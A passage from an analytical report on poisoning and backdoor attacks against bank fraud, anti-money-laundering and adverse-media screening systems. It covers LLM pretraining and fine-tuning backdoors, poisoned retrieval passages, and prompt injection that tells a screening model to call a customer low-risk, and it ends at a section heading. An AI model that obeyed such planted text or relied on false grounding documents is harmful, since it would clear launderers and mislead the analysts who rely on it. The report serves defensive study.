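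Two poisoned records per group member raised the error rate in the worst-hit group by 66.7 percentage points. The average rise was 36.7 points across the five worst-hit groups and 22.4 across the ten worst. The attack on the worst-hit group used few poisoned records. The paper gives the number as 48, but its results also list 48 as the group's size, which would imply about 96. With one poisoned record per member, the average collateral damage for the five worst-hit groups was 1.4 points.

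These results are for the most vulnerable groups, and most others would have been affected less. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on many groups in the same dataset and again found that vulnerability varied widely. Jagielski and colleagues expect groups near the decision boundary to be easier targets, because the model's predictions for them are already uncertain. A criminal cannot assume that the group they are able to join is a vulnerable one.

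The study also includes a theorem about models that decide each group's label from that group's records alone. Suppose the smallest group makes up a share α of n training records. Then, with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−αn/2</sup>, fewer than 2αn poisoned records give the attack a better-than-even chance of changing the model. The attacker adds roughly as many poisoned records as the group has true ones, enough to outweigh them. For a group with an expected four records in a million, fewer than eight poisoned records are enough, with a probability of at least 86%.

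The tree in the example needed more poison because it did not separate the group from other records until the poison was added. Jagielski and colleagues note that their theorem covers nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a record by the most similar known cases, and that some evidence suggests neural networks behave similarly. But no group in their experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned records per member. Real models also learn from records outside the group, which gives the group some protection.

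Collateral damage is hard to translate into fraud detection. If fraud makes up 0.2% of transfers, missing every fraud would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a loss of 1.4 points would have to come mostly from false alarms. Adding legitimate-looking records to a fraud model's training data should not produce thousands of false alarms. UCI Adult is different because it has many people in both income classes, and errors there can go in either direction.

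### Two insurance models, two different results

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a real financial setting. Most of the team worked at Debeka, a German insurer. They attacked two kinds of insurance model, using both gradient-boosted trees and a neural network for each.

One pair of models, used for pricing rather than fraud detection, predicted how much a customer would claim on health insurance. The attacker added records to the 11,123 in the training set, each combining certain customer characteristics with a low claim amount. A single added record roughly halved the prediction for an identical customer. A few more also lowered the prediction for other customers who shared the pattern. The models' overall error did not noticeably change with up to thirty added records, or 0.27% of the training set.

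The other pair of models detected fraud in car insurance claims, and most of the attacks on them failed. The training set had 12,335 claims, about 6% of them fraudulent. The researchers tried three patterns. When they added exact copies of one claim, it usually took at least 200 before the model classified even that claim as legitimate. When they varied the other features so that only the pattern stayed the same, the tree model resisted all three attacks. The neural network eventually misclassified one of the added claims, but it did not reliably apply the pattern to similar claims, even after 1,000 added records.

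One pattern needed fewer copies than the others. Forty were enough to make the neural network pass the copied claim, although getting it to pass similar claims still took more than 200. The researchers attribute the low number mostly to one car make that appeared just three times in the training data. Few clean records contradicted the false association, which fits the explanation in the forty-record example.

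Precision and recall stayed constant whether the attacks on the fraud models worked or failed, even when the added records equalled 8% of the original training set.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the fraud models resisted because they were simpler, had more features, and had been tuned for high recall. The tree model's published settings illustrate the last explanation, since they weight each fraud about 60 times as heavily as a legitimate claim. With that weighting, the three frauds in the forty-record example would count as 180 records, against 41 legitimate ones. The pattern would still look 81% fraudulent, and the attacker would need to add about 180 records instead of forty.

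The tree model also allowed no leaf with fewer than 170 records, so it could not have split off a group of 44. A far more complex version with a minimum of 20 was much easier to attack. The researchers changed several settings at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum leaf size. But it suggests that routine choices about model complexity affect how easily someone can plant a narrow blind spot.

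The fraud models' resistance came with many false alarms. They caught 95.7% of frauds in the test set, but the tree model flagged 727 of 1,542 claims, almost half, and only about 12% of those were fraudulent. A bank that can review only one transfer in 200 could not flag such a large share, and it should not assume that its own model would be as hard to attack.

### Credit cards and the wrong measure

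In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) tested a random forest, XGBoost and AdaBoost, which also combines many simple models, on real card transactions from September 2013. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training records and 15% of the legitimate ones, and compared a backdoor with random and strategic label changes.

Fashoto and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1. The random forest scored 0.89 with the backdoor, which they describe as the highest robustness in their comparison. AdaBoost did worst, scoring 0.62 after strategic label changes.

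The random forest's score of 0.89 is weak evidence that it resisted the backdoor. If the test data were mostly ordinary transactions, the score would be high even if the backdoor had worked, and only an attack success rate could distinguish the two cases. The comparison is more informative about label changes, which are meant to reduce performance overall.

The experiment also used a very large amount of poison. At a bank with a million training records, 2,000 of them frauds, the same shares would mean altering about 100 frauds and 150,000 legitimate transactions. An attacker who could do that would have near-total control of the data. We can learn little from the experiment about whether a few dozen well-chosen records could hide one kind of card fraud.

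### Sequences of purchases

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* tested backdoors in four neural networks that read sequences of transactions, using public data from bank clients. The sequences listed only each purchase's merchant category. The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups the client belonged to, and whether the client was married, but none was trained to detect fraud.

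The researchers poisoned 10% of the training sequences by adding transactions from selected merchant categories and reversing each sequence's label. The attack worked with fewer added transactions when the categories were rare. The table shows the version of the attack that hid the backdoor in the weights of two rare categories and left the rest of the network unchanged. The last column shows the share of altered test sequences for which the model gave the reversed answer. The ranges cover the four networks.

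| Task | Client sequences | Accuracy without the trigger | Reversed answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the bank | 3,890 | 55–64% | 41–67% |
| Age group | 29,862 | 58–64% | 48–76% |
| Marital status | 721,580 | 62–63% | 82–86% |

Accuracy on clean sequences was identical before and after this attack, because the model's behaviour changed only when one of the two rare categories appeared. The attack worked consistently only for marital status. In the worst case, the model gave the reversed answer 41% of the time, but the clean version of that model was already wrong on about 38% of ordinary sequences, so the backdoor had very little effect.

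A second version used a separate step that recognised the trigger and switched to a corrupted output. This succeeded on 95% to almost 100% of sequences with the trigger, but the complete model agreed with a separately trained clean model on only 71% to 89% of ordinary cases. The researchers do not report how often two clean models would agree with each other, so it is hard to know whether a bank would find that level of agreement suspicious.

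Both versions require control of the training process as well as the data. A dishonest vendor may have that control, but a customer who makes unusual purchases does not. For that customer, the relevant results are from poisoned data alone. Those results varied a great deal between datasets and models, and in some runs the backdoor did not work at all.

### Networks of accounts

Money laundering often shows up in the connections between accounts more than in any single payment. A graph neural network treats accounts as points and transactions as links, and scores each account partly from the accounts it is linked to. The trigger pattern can therefore be a connection, even if the account's own record contains no unusual values.

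*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) gives an example from cryptocurrency. A criminal's account becomes linked to a trigger account because both use the same smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The corrupted model has learned to treat accounts with this link as legitimate. The example illustrates how such a backdoor could work, but it is not a measured result on a laundering model.

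Experiments on other graphs suggest that the amount of poison can be tiny. Yang et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, attacked graph models trained by vertical federated learning, in which each institution holds only part of the information. Their attack needed only four points from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on three common datasets with three kinds of model, and accuracy on the main task hardly fell.

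Triggers can look ordinary in graphs as well. In *Stealthy yet Effective*, Wang et al. (2025) trained their attack to avoid unusual connections and features. They report high success rates even though the poisoned examples had correct labels, and a trigger that was harder to notice than those of earlier attacks. The models they attacked classified whole graphs, whereas a bank usually wants to score a single account or transaction.

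Graph experiments can easily give an attacker too much power. A launderer can choose where to send their own money but cannot redirect payments between strangers. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) studies laundering models and, in its main tests, restricts the attacker to changes that a criminal could plausibly make. A separate test lets the attacker redirect any transaction to almost any account, which the paper calls implausible. The study covers evasion and does not poison the training data, but backdoor experiments need the same restriction. No one seems to have published a test of a backdoor in a laundering model under such limits.

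### Would this work on a production fraud model?

The same mechanism very probably applies to fraud detection models. Any model flexible enough to learn a rare type of fraud from a few dozen examples can also learn a rare exception from that many. A bank cannot remove this ability without making the model worse at detecting new kinds of fraud. It can make narrow exceptions harder to learn, for instance by raising the minimum leaf size, but that also makes small fraud patterns harder to learn.

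The published success rates are much less reliable as a guide. Most of the near-perfect results come from tasks other than fraud detection, and the models in the financial tasks were often weak. The loan models in Pleiter and colleagues' study were 66% to 67% accurate. The purchase-history models were 55% to 64% accurate, on data where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When the ordinary features predict the answer this poorly, a consistent trigger can easily outweigh them. In a fraudulent transfer, the trigger may have to outweigh much stronger evidence, such as a new device, a new payee and an emptied account.

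The amount of poison used in these experiments is also hard to translate to a bank. With a million training records, even 3% would be 30,000, more than almost anyone except a vendor or a senior insider could insert. But these percentages come from data with far more balanced classes than fraud data. If the number of poisoned records relative to genuine examples of the pattern matters most, as the subpopulation experiments suggest, a few dozen could be enough. The car insurance results suggest otherwise, since hundreds of poisoned records failed in a training set of only 12,335. None of these experiments tested a few dozen records sharing one pattern in a large dataset where only one or two transactions in a thousand are frauds, so the disagreement is unresolved.

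The way the bank prepares its data could determine whether the attack works. Suppose the bank keeps every fraud but only a random 5% of legitimate records, to make the classes more even. On average, two of the forty poisoned records would remain, fewer than the three frauds. An attacker who did not know about the sampling would probably fail. Removing duplicates would defeat an attack that relied on identical copies. Banks take these steps for other reasons, so a bank may have some protection without having planned it, and may lose that protection when developers change the procedure.

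In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the trigger directly into the test records. A criminal has to produce it through real transactions and cannot set many of the features directly. They may have to prepare an account for months to reach a certain average balance, account age and number of recent payments, and must still be able to move enough money to make the effort worthwhile. Kühlem and colleagues make a similar point about insurance, where customers cannot change their age or city to fit a pattern without making a false statement.

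Broad groups are more attractive to a criminal than elaborate triggers because opening the right type of account is easier than reproducing an exact combination of computed values. But a broader group contains more genuine frauds with correct labels, so the attacker needs more poisoned records to outweigh them, and the detector loses more recall if the attack succeeds. An insider who dismisses alerts on real fraud avoids part of this problem, because each dismissal leaves one fewer correctly labeled fraud to outweigh. In the forty-record example, though, the tree would still need enough records with the pattern to split it off.

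## How can false text or documents blind a language model that screens for financial crime?

A language model that helps with screening works with text, whereas the models in the previous section learned from tables, purchase histories and networks. False text in the language model's training data can change the model itself. False text can also enter the grounding data, which the system looks up to answer a question, and give the unchanged model something false to rely on. Either way, the system may report that it found nothing adverse about a customer the bank ought to investigate.

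### False text in the training data

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Its developers then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A bank may fine-tune it again on its own case files. Anyone who publishes on the web has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data, but tampering with fine-tuning data usually requires an insider or a contractor.

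Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. For a large model, even 0.1% is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers, mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random, to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

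The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so training on over twenty times as much clean text did not protect the largest model. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

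Ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger phrase, so little clean data contradicts the poison, as in the forty-record example. Genuine articles may contain a company's name, however, so an attacker would probably need more documents to change a model's answers about a well-known company than about an obscure one.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied made the model produce gibberish, which would not help a money launderer, and they did not test whether it would survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

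The backdoor survived in the largest model when 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The agent produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was wording that occurs naturally in users' requests, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker had to plant. In both cases, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks.

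Backdoors can therefore survive clean training, but the figure of 250 documents does not apply to more useful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden requests to other software. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training set, but it had to be several times higher than 250.

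In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned text could make a model favour one company over another, which is closer to what a criminal might want. The text did shift the models' preferences. After fine-tuning on clean data, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but less than 15% remained in the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion). Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models retained more of the backdoor. Hu's team planted a fixed command rather than a general preference and measured success differently, so it is unclear which trend a screening model would follow.

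Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

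Poisoning a model's pretraining data would still be an impractical way to help one customer pass a bank's checks, because the criminal would have to guess which model the bank will use a year or two later and hope that the effect survives fine-tuning. If a bank fine-tunes on its own case notes, an insider could poison the model more directly, although the *SilentCall* results suggest that this might take hundreds of notes. Planting a false document in the grounding data avoids most of these difficulties.

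### How a planted document changes an answer

Suppose an analyst asks whether a company has links to money laundering. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system has already split its documents into passages and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into an embedding too, and scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. It then gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten of them.

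Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, made the first systematic study of how false passages can corrupt such a system. Call the question Q, the genuine passages C, the planted ones F, and the answer the attacker wants R. The attack has to meet two conditions:

- Retrieval: at least one passage from F is in Top<sub>k</sub>(Q, C ∪ F), the k passages closest to the question.
- Generation: when the language model receives Q and those k passages, its answer is R.

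A false passage works only if the system retrieves it and it leads the model to the false answer. In one test, passages that only resembled the question reached the model every time but produced the false answer for just 3% of questions. Passages that contained only the false claim produced it for 69%, because the system retrieved fewer than half of them. Passages designed to meet both conditions produced it for 97%.

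The main experiments used three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, with 100 factual questions for each. The attacker could plant five passages per question but could not read the collection or query the language model. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three collections.

These figures depend heavily on how many passages the system retrieves. It retrieved five, and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received no genuine passages. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more, the attack's success rate fell.

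A criminal who wants to pass a screening check may have an easier task than the attacker in these experiments, because the model only has to miss the adverse article, not repeat a particular false claim. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) focuses on retrieval, the stage before the model writes anything, when a planted document can push legitimate evidence out of the k passages the model receives. If those passages are five harmless articles about the customer, even a perfect summary of them will contain nothing adverse.

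### Do the attacks work on more realistic systems?

Later tests mostly found lower success rates for the original attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested what appear to be two versions of PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 62% and 64% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% on the same dataset. But two other targeted attacks in the 2025 test reached 88% and 89%, so the lower figures do not mean that retrieval systems have become safe.

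Real systems also process documents before storing them. According to *Confundo* (2026), this can break up a planted passage so that it no longer matches the question, and even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. The paper also presents an attack designed to withstand such processing, so a bank should not rely on processing as a lasting defence. An attack's success also depends on the language model. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), ordinary planted documents succeeded less than 31% of the time against two reasoning models, but the rate rose above 90% when the attacker also corrupted the retrieval model.

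*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the system retrieves more planted passages than passages with the correct answer. A few false articles would rarely outnumber the genuine ones about a large listed company, which has thousands written about it. A shell company registered last year may have no genuine coverage, so planted pages could make up almost everything the system finds. The attack is therefore easiest against the customers a bank knows least about.

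The percentages themselves don't transfer to financial screening. Zou and colleagues tested questions with short, factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive. "Does this customer pose a money-laundering risk?" has no such answer, and a system may weigh the evidence for it differently.

### News about a customer

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a working prototype of such a system. It searches the web for a person's name and opens the first ten results. A language model then answers three questions about each document: whether it describes someone with that name, how negative it is, and how risky the activity in it is. The system averages the scores across documents. Finally, the language model reviews all the scores and the reasons for them and gives a final risk score from 0 to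 1.

In tests of the system with three language models, people under US sanctions scored 0.73 to 0.86 on average, and well-published computer scientists scored 0.02 to 0.03. People on regulators' watchlists, such as those fined or banned by a regulator, averaged only 0.17 to 0.18. This suggests that the system separates extreme cases well but has much less room for error with people in the middle, who may be more typical of the customers a bank struggles to assess.

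Chernakov and colleagues did not test planted documents, but they warn that the system will entirely miss adverse news that ranks too low in the search results. The table shows how much ranking could matter, assuming that each adverse article scores 0.9 for negativity and every other article scores 0.

| Adverse articles among the first ten results | Average negativity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
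| 0 | 0 |

The final review could still pick out a single remaining adverse article, because the language model receives the individual scores as well as the average, but it would have nothing to find if none were left. The person who pushed the articles down the rankings would not have needed access to the bank or knowledge of which language model it used.

### Eliminalia

Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management company, was selling this kind of service years before banks began to use language models for screening. In *The Gravediggers*, written for the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories, Rueckert (2023) reported on nearly 50,000 leaked company documents, which cover about 1,500 current and former clients in 50 countries. Some were ordinary people who wanted malicious material removed, but according to OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023), part of the same investigation, hundreds had been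 accused or convicted of crimes including fraud, drug trafficking and money laundering.

The company first tried to get articles deleted. Its staff sent legal demands under false names, some posing as European Union officials. In other cases, someone copied an article to another website, gave the copy an earlier date, and accused the original publisher of breaching copyright. A small Mexican news outlet removed an investigation after its hosting company threatened to take the whole site offline over such a claim.

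If an article stayed online, Eliminalia tried to bury it. Qurium (2023), a Swedish non-profit that hosts and protects news sites, traced about 600 fake news sites to a single company and linked that company to Eliminalia. Rueckert counts 622 sites and 3,350 articles on them that named clients, usually favourably. In one email, an employee offered to publish articles about an imaginary person with the client's name and a distinguished career. OCCRP describes an Italian company that had paid Eliminalia to remove reports of a US fine over equipment it supplied to the Syrian government. Soon afterwards, large numbers of articles mentioning the company appeared online, on subjects such as K-pop and blockchain. The company said it had hired Eliminalia only to remove content by legal means.

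One contract that OCCRP saw promised to push unwanted items to the third page of search results. Where the reports give both the fee and the number of articles a client wanted gone, the price works out to roughly €400 to €1,400 per article, which is very little for someone with millions to launder.

Eliminalia targeted people who used search engines, and neither investigation shows that its work fooled a language model. OCCRP notes that buried search results could change the outcome of a bank's due-diligence check, but it documents no case of this. A Google spokesperson also disputed that artificial links guarantee a higher ranking.

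Even so, the same methods could work against an automated system, and pushing an article down to the third page of search results could work better than it does against a person. At ten results a page, the third page begins with result 21. A suspicious analyst might click that far, but Chernakov and colleagues' prototype stops at ten results for every customer. Invented namesakes are also a problem because, by default, the prototype checks whether a document describes a person with the customer's name, and an article about an imaginary namesake does. The researchers suggest adding details such as a date of birth to tell people apart, but a false article could leave those details out.

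### Registers, watchlists and allow-lists

Company registers look more authoritative than news sites, but companies supply much of the content themselves, and not every register verifies it. A false entry about a company's owner would then reach the screening system from an official source. Several websites may copy the entry, and the system could mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

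Official sanctions lists are much harder to corrupt at the source. The bank's own copy, or the one its data supplier delivers, is more vulnerable. Deleting a name from that copy or changing its spelling could make a search for it return no match.

Banks also keep allow-lists of customers and payees that analysts have already cleared, to avoid investigating the same false alarm repeatedly. An allow-list entry is particularly dangerous grounding data because the system may be set up to skip further checks on anyone listed. The entry can then take effect without competing with other passages or changing the model's judgment. Most outsiders cannot add an entry, but an analyst with the right permissions can, as can anyone who takes over that analyst's account.

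### How one wrong clearance becomes a precedent

Notes on closed alerts are useful grounding data because they show how experienced analysts handled similar cases, but a mistake in one note can spread without any retraining.

Suppose a bank's system retrieves the five most similar closed cases for each new alert and drafts a recommendation. A new payment pattern raises an alert, and an analyst wrongly clears it with the note "consistent with seasonal trade, no concerns". When the pattern raises a second alert, that note is the only close precedent. The system recommends clearing the alert, a busy analyst agrees, and the bank saves another note with much the same wording. If this keeps happening, all five notes retrieved for the sixth alert will support clearance and look like separate judgements, even though the last four are based on the first.

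If another analyst then investigates the seventh alert properly and reports it, the file holds six wrong notes and one right one. The next retrieval of five notes will include at least four wrong ones. A successful PoisonedRAG attack also makes wrong passages outnumber right ones, but here no outsider planted them.

A note that is correct about one case can also be misleading when applied to a later one. For example, an analyst may clear several small payments because the customer produced genuine invoices. If the system retrieves that note when the same customer sends fifty times as much to a new payee, the old explanation may seem to cover the new payment even though it doesn't.

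This example is deduced from how retrieval works, and how often a language model would follow such precedents is an open question. The problem resembles label feedback but can spread faster, since a new note can affect the next alert. It should also be easier to repair, because the bank can withdraw a false note without retraining anything, as long as it knows which later notes relied on the false one.

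### False facts and hidden instructions

A document can also mislead a language model through prompt injection, in which the text contains an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to report that the customer is low-risk. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a separate class of attack from data poisoning. One kind they list uses invisible or look-alike characters.

Prompt injection exploits a model that fails to separate instructions from material it should only read. False information can mislead even a model that follows only the bank's instructions. For example, a fake article saying that a court acquitted the customer contains no command, and the model uses it as the bank intended it to use news.

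Zou and colleagues compared planting instructions with planting false knowledge. Instructions produced the attacker's answer for 62%, 93% and 71% of the questions in the three datasets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for false knowledge. Part of the gap arose because the system retrieved fewer of the passages with instructions on two of the datasets. On the other dataset, where it retrieved nearly all of both kinds, the gap was only six percentage points.

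The defences against injected instructions and false articles differ more than the two attacks' success rates do. Against injected instructions, a bank can strip out invisible characters, search documents for commands, and stop the language model from closing alerts by itself. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detected injected instructions with few errors. These defences do little against a well-written false article, because its only flaw is that it is untrue. Someone has to compare the article with other evidence to discover that.

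### Filters and larger searches

Some defences look for passages that seem unnatural. Zou and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They also tested paraphrasing, and concluded that neither was enough. *Confundo* reports that rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness, but half of a 97% success rate is still far too high for a bank.

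Retrieving more documents makes it harder for planted ones to crowd out the rest. If an attacker has planted five passages and the system retrieves twenty, at least fifteen come from other sources. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes RAGuard, a defence that retrieves a larger set and then filters it. This should help most with customers who have a long public record. For a new shell company, the extra results may be irrelevant pages about other firms with similar names.

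*SeCon-RAG* (2025) instead filters documents using a small reference set that people have checked. The researchers selected ten clean documents by hand for each dataset in their experiments. A bank could do something similar for large corporate clients, but probably not for every retail customer.

A lower attack success rate does not prove that a filter makes the system more reliable. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoned documents, and with and without a defence. The defences blocked some attacks but could also make the system give the attacker's answer where it had not done so undefended. The ranking of defences changed with the definition of a successful attack. A bank that tests a filter should therefore also count the customers whom the system wrongly clears only when the filter is on.

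### Approved sources

A bank can restrict searches to a list of trusted publishers and registers. This would exclude most of Eliminalia's fake sites, as long as the system checks the exact web address. Some of those sites had names similar to those of real newspapers, and one used an address that resembled *Le Monde*'s.

An approved-source list can miss serious allegations because they often appear first in small or local outlets. The Mexican investigation that Eliminalia's client wanted removed came from a regional site that few European banks would think to include. If the only report of a scandal has been deleted, a search limited to approved sources will also find nothing, unless the bank or its news supplier has kept a copy.

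It may be better for the system to clear a customer only on evidence from approved sources, and to send the case to an analyst if any source carries an adverse report. A malicious competitor could then create extra work for analysts by publishing false accusations, but that is easier to put right than a missed money launderer. Chernakov and colleagues' prototype can already exclude some kinds of website, though they do not report how this changes its scores.

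### Independent confirmation

Requiring several sources to agree is only useful if the sources are independent. Eliminalia's network could have supplied hundreds of confirmations to a system that simply counted sites. Qurium connected the sites through their shared internet addresses and copyright pages. A screening system could check for similar links and count all the sites with one apparent owner as a single source. It could do the same for near-identical articles, and for case notes that rest on the same earlier decision.

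Sources of different kinds are harder to corrupt together, because someone who can publish a flattering article usually cannot also alter court records, a sanctions list and the company register. Chernakov and colleagues recommend combining news with these official records, but have not yet built or measured such a system. Even then, a majority vote would be the wrong rule, because nine sources that don't mention a conviction do not contradict a court record that does.

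### Citations and the analyst

Many systems cite a source for each claim so that an analyst can check it. An analyst who opens the cited document will notice if the model invented or misread something. But if the document itself is false and the model summarised it correctly, the citation will appear to confirm the answer.

Citations are also least useful when the system reports that it found nothing, because they don't show the analyst which documents it missed. For higher-risk customers, the analyst could run a separate search before reading the system's conclusion, using a different search engine, the customer's former names and the names of business partners. A bank would have to reserve such searches for a minority of cases, since they take time and the main reason for using the system is to save it. Shell companies with a short public record are good candidates, because a few planted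 pages can dominate what the system finds about them.

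## Why do ordinary validation and monitoring miss the blind spot?

Crude poisoning is easy to notice. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to detect fraud in a million insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels and retrained it. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, and recall fell from 88% to 47%. An insurer that tested the second model before using it would have rejected it.

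The exact figures are doubtful because they are inconsistent. Given the reported recall and false positive rate, an accuracy of 74.5% would require about 45% of the claims to be fraudulent, but the reported precision implies that less than 4% were. With so little fraud, accuracy should have been about 95%. The experiment is best read as an illustration, though nobody would overlook such a large fall in recall.

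The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that attacks meant to do general damage usually show up in standard performance measures, but it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a vendor's model with general damage would usually fail the buyer's validation, but one with a backdoor would not.

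### Too few frauds to test on

To validate a model, a bank scores records the model did not train on and compares the results with the labels. In the forty-record example, training on the poisoned records caused a decision tree to pass a rare pattern that accounted for three of 2,000 frauds. Recall fell from 90.00% to 89.85%.

Suppose the bank validates the tree on 200,000 other transfers, 400 of them fraudulent. The expected number of frauds with the pattern is 400 × 3/2,000, or 0.6. The chance that the validation set contains none is

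(1 − 0.0015)<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.55.

There is a 55% chance that the poisoned tree has the same recall as a clean one. If the set contains one fraud in the blind spot, the tree misses 41 frauds instead of 40.

The bank cannot distinguish a difference that small from random variation in which frauds the sample contains. The standard error of recall, the typical gap between measured and true recall, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which is ten times the change the bank would need to detect. Reducing the standard error to half that change would take 160,000 frauds, or about 80 million transfers at this fraud rate.

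Measuring recall separately for each type of payment or customer is of limited help. If the pattern belongs to a segment with 40 of the 400 frauds, that segment's recall is expected to fall by 1.5 points, but the standard error rises to 4.7 points. Very fine segments may have no test data. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 groups, some did not appear in the test set.

Validation can even favor the poisoned model. If poisoned records are as common in the validation set as in the training data, the validation set will contain about eight. A clean tree would flag all eight, and the bank would count them as false alarms. The poisoned tree would pass them and miss an expected 0.6 frauds, so its accuracy would probably be slightly higher.

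### Frauds that count as legitimate

The calculation above assumes that every fraud in the validation set is labeled correctly. But label feedback marks missed frauds as "legitimate", and these mislabeled examples can end up in the test set as well as the training data. When the model misses them in testing, the bank counts its mistakes as correct decisions.

The recall that a bank can measure is therefore

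measured recall = frauds caught / (frauds caught + missed frauds that someone later identified).

Suppose 50 customers are laundering money and the model flags 20 of them, so its true recall is 40%. If the bank later learns about three of the 30 the model missed, measured recall is 20 out of 23, or 87%. If the bank learns about none of them, measured recall is 100%.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors order a definitive test only for some patients, they can misjudge the accuracy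 of the cheaper test they use on everyone. The problem is not specific to poisoning, but it helps hide a poisoned model's blind spot. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured only on known outcomes may be overstated where it matters most.

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) measured a related effect on more than 500,000 online applications to open accounts at a large bank. A bank that blocks an application never learns whether it was fraudulent, but commonly labels it as fraud when it retrains its model. The team simulated this over several rounds of retraining. The false positive rate on the validation data was 5%, the limit the team had set, but it was far higher on the true labels, reaching about 30% for older applicants in the last round.

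In that experiment, the wrong labels came from honest customers whom the bank had blocked. Pombal and colleagues assume that fraud mislabeled as legitimate is eventually discovered and its label corrected. This is plausible for fraudulent accounts, since the bank is left with an unpaid debt. How far it holds for other crimes depends on who loses money and whether they notice.

Customer complaints correct the labels for stolen cards and emptied accounts, as long as the bank waits for them before building its test set. Scam victims may be too embarrassed to report that they sent the money themselves. In insurance fraud, the insurer is the victim and has no reason to question a claim it believed. Money laundering and sanctions evasion usually have no victim to complain. A blind spot for stolen cards will therefore probably show up in complaints even if validation misses it, but one for laundering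 may not show up anywhere in the bank's own data.

A bank cannot easily correct for this with statistics. The usual method gives extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If nobody has ever investigated a passed transfer with the pattern, the bank has no such case to give extra weight to. It can only get one by investigating some of the transactions that its model passed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods for evaluation under selective labels, but the data still come from the decision system that the bank wants to check.

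### Drift monitors

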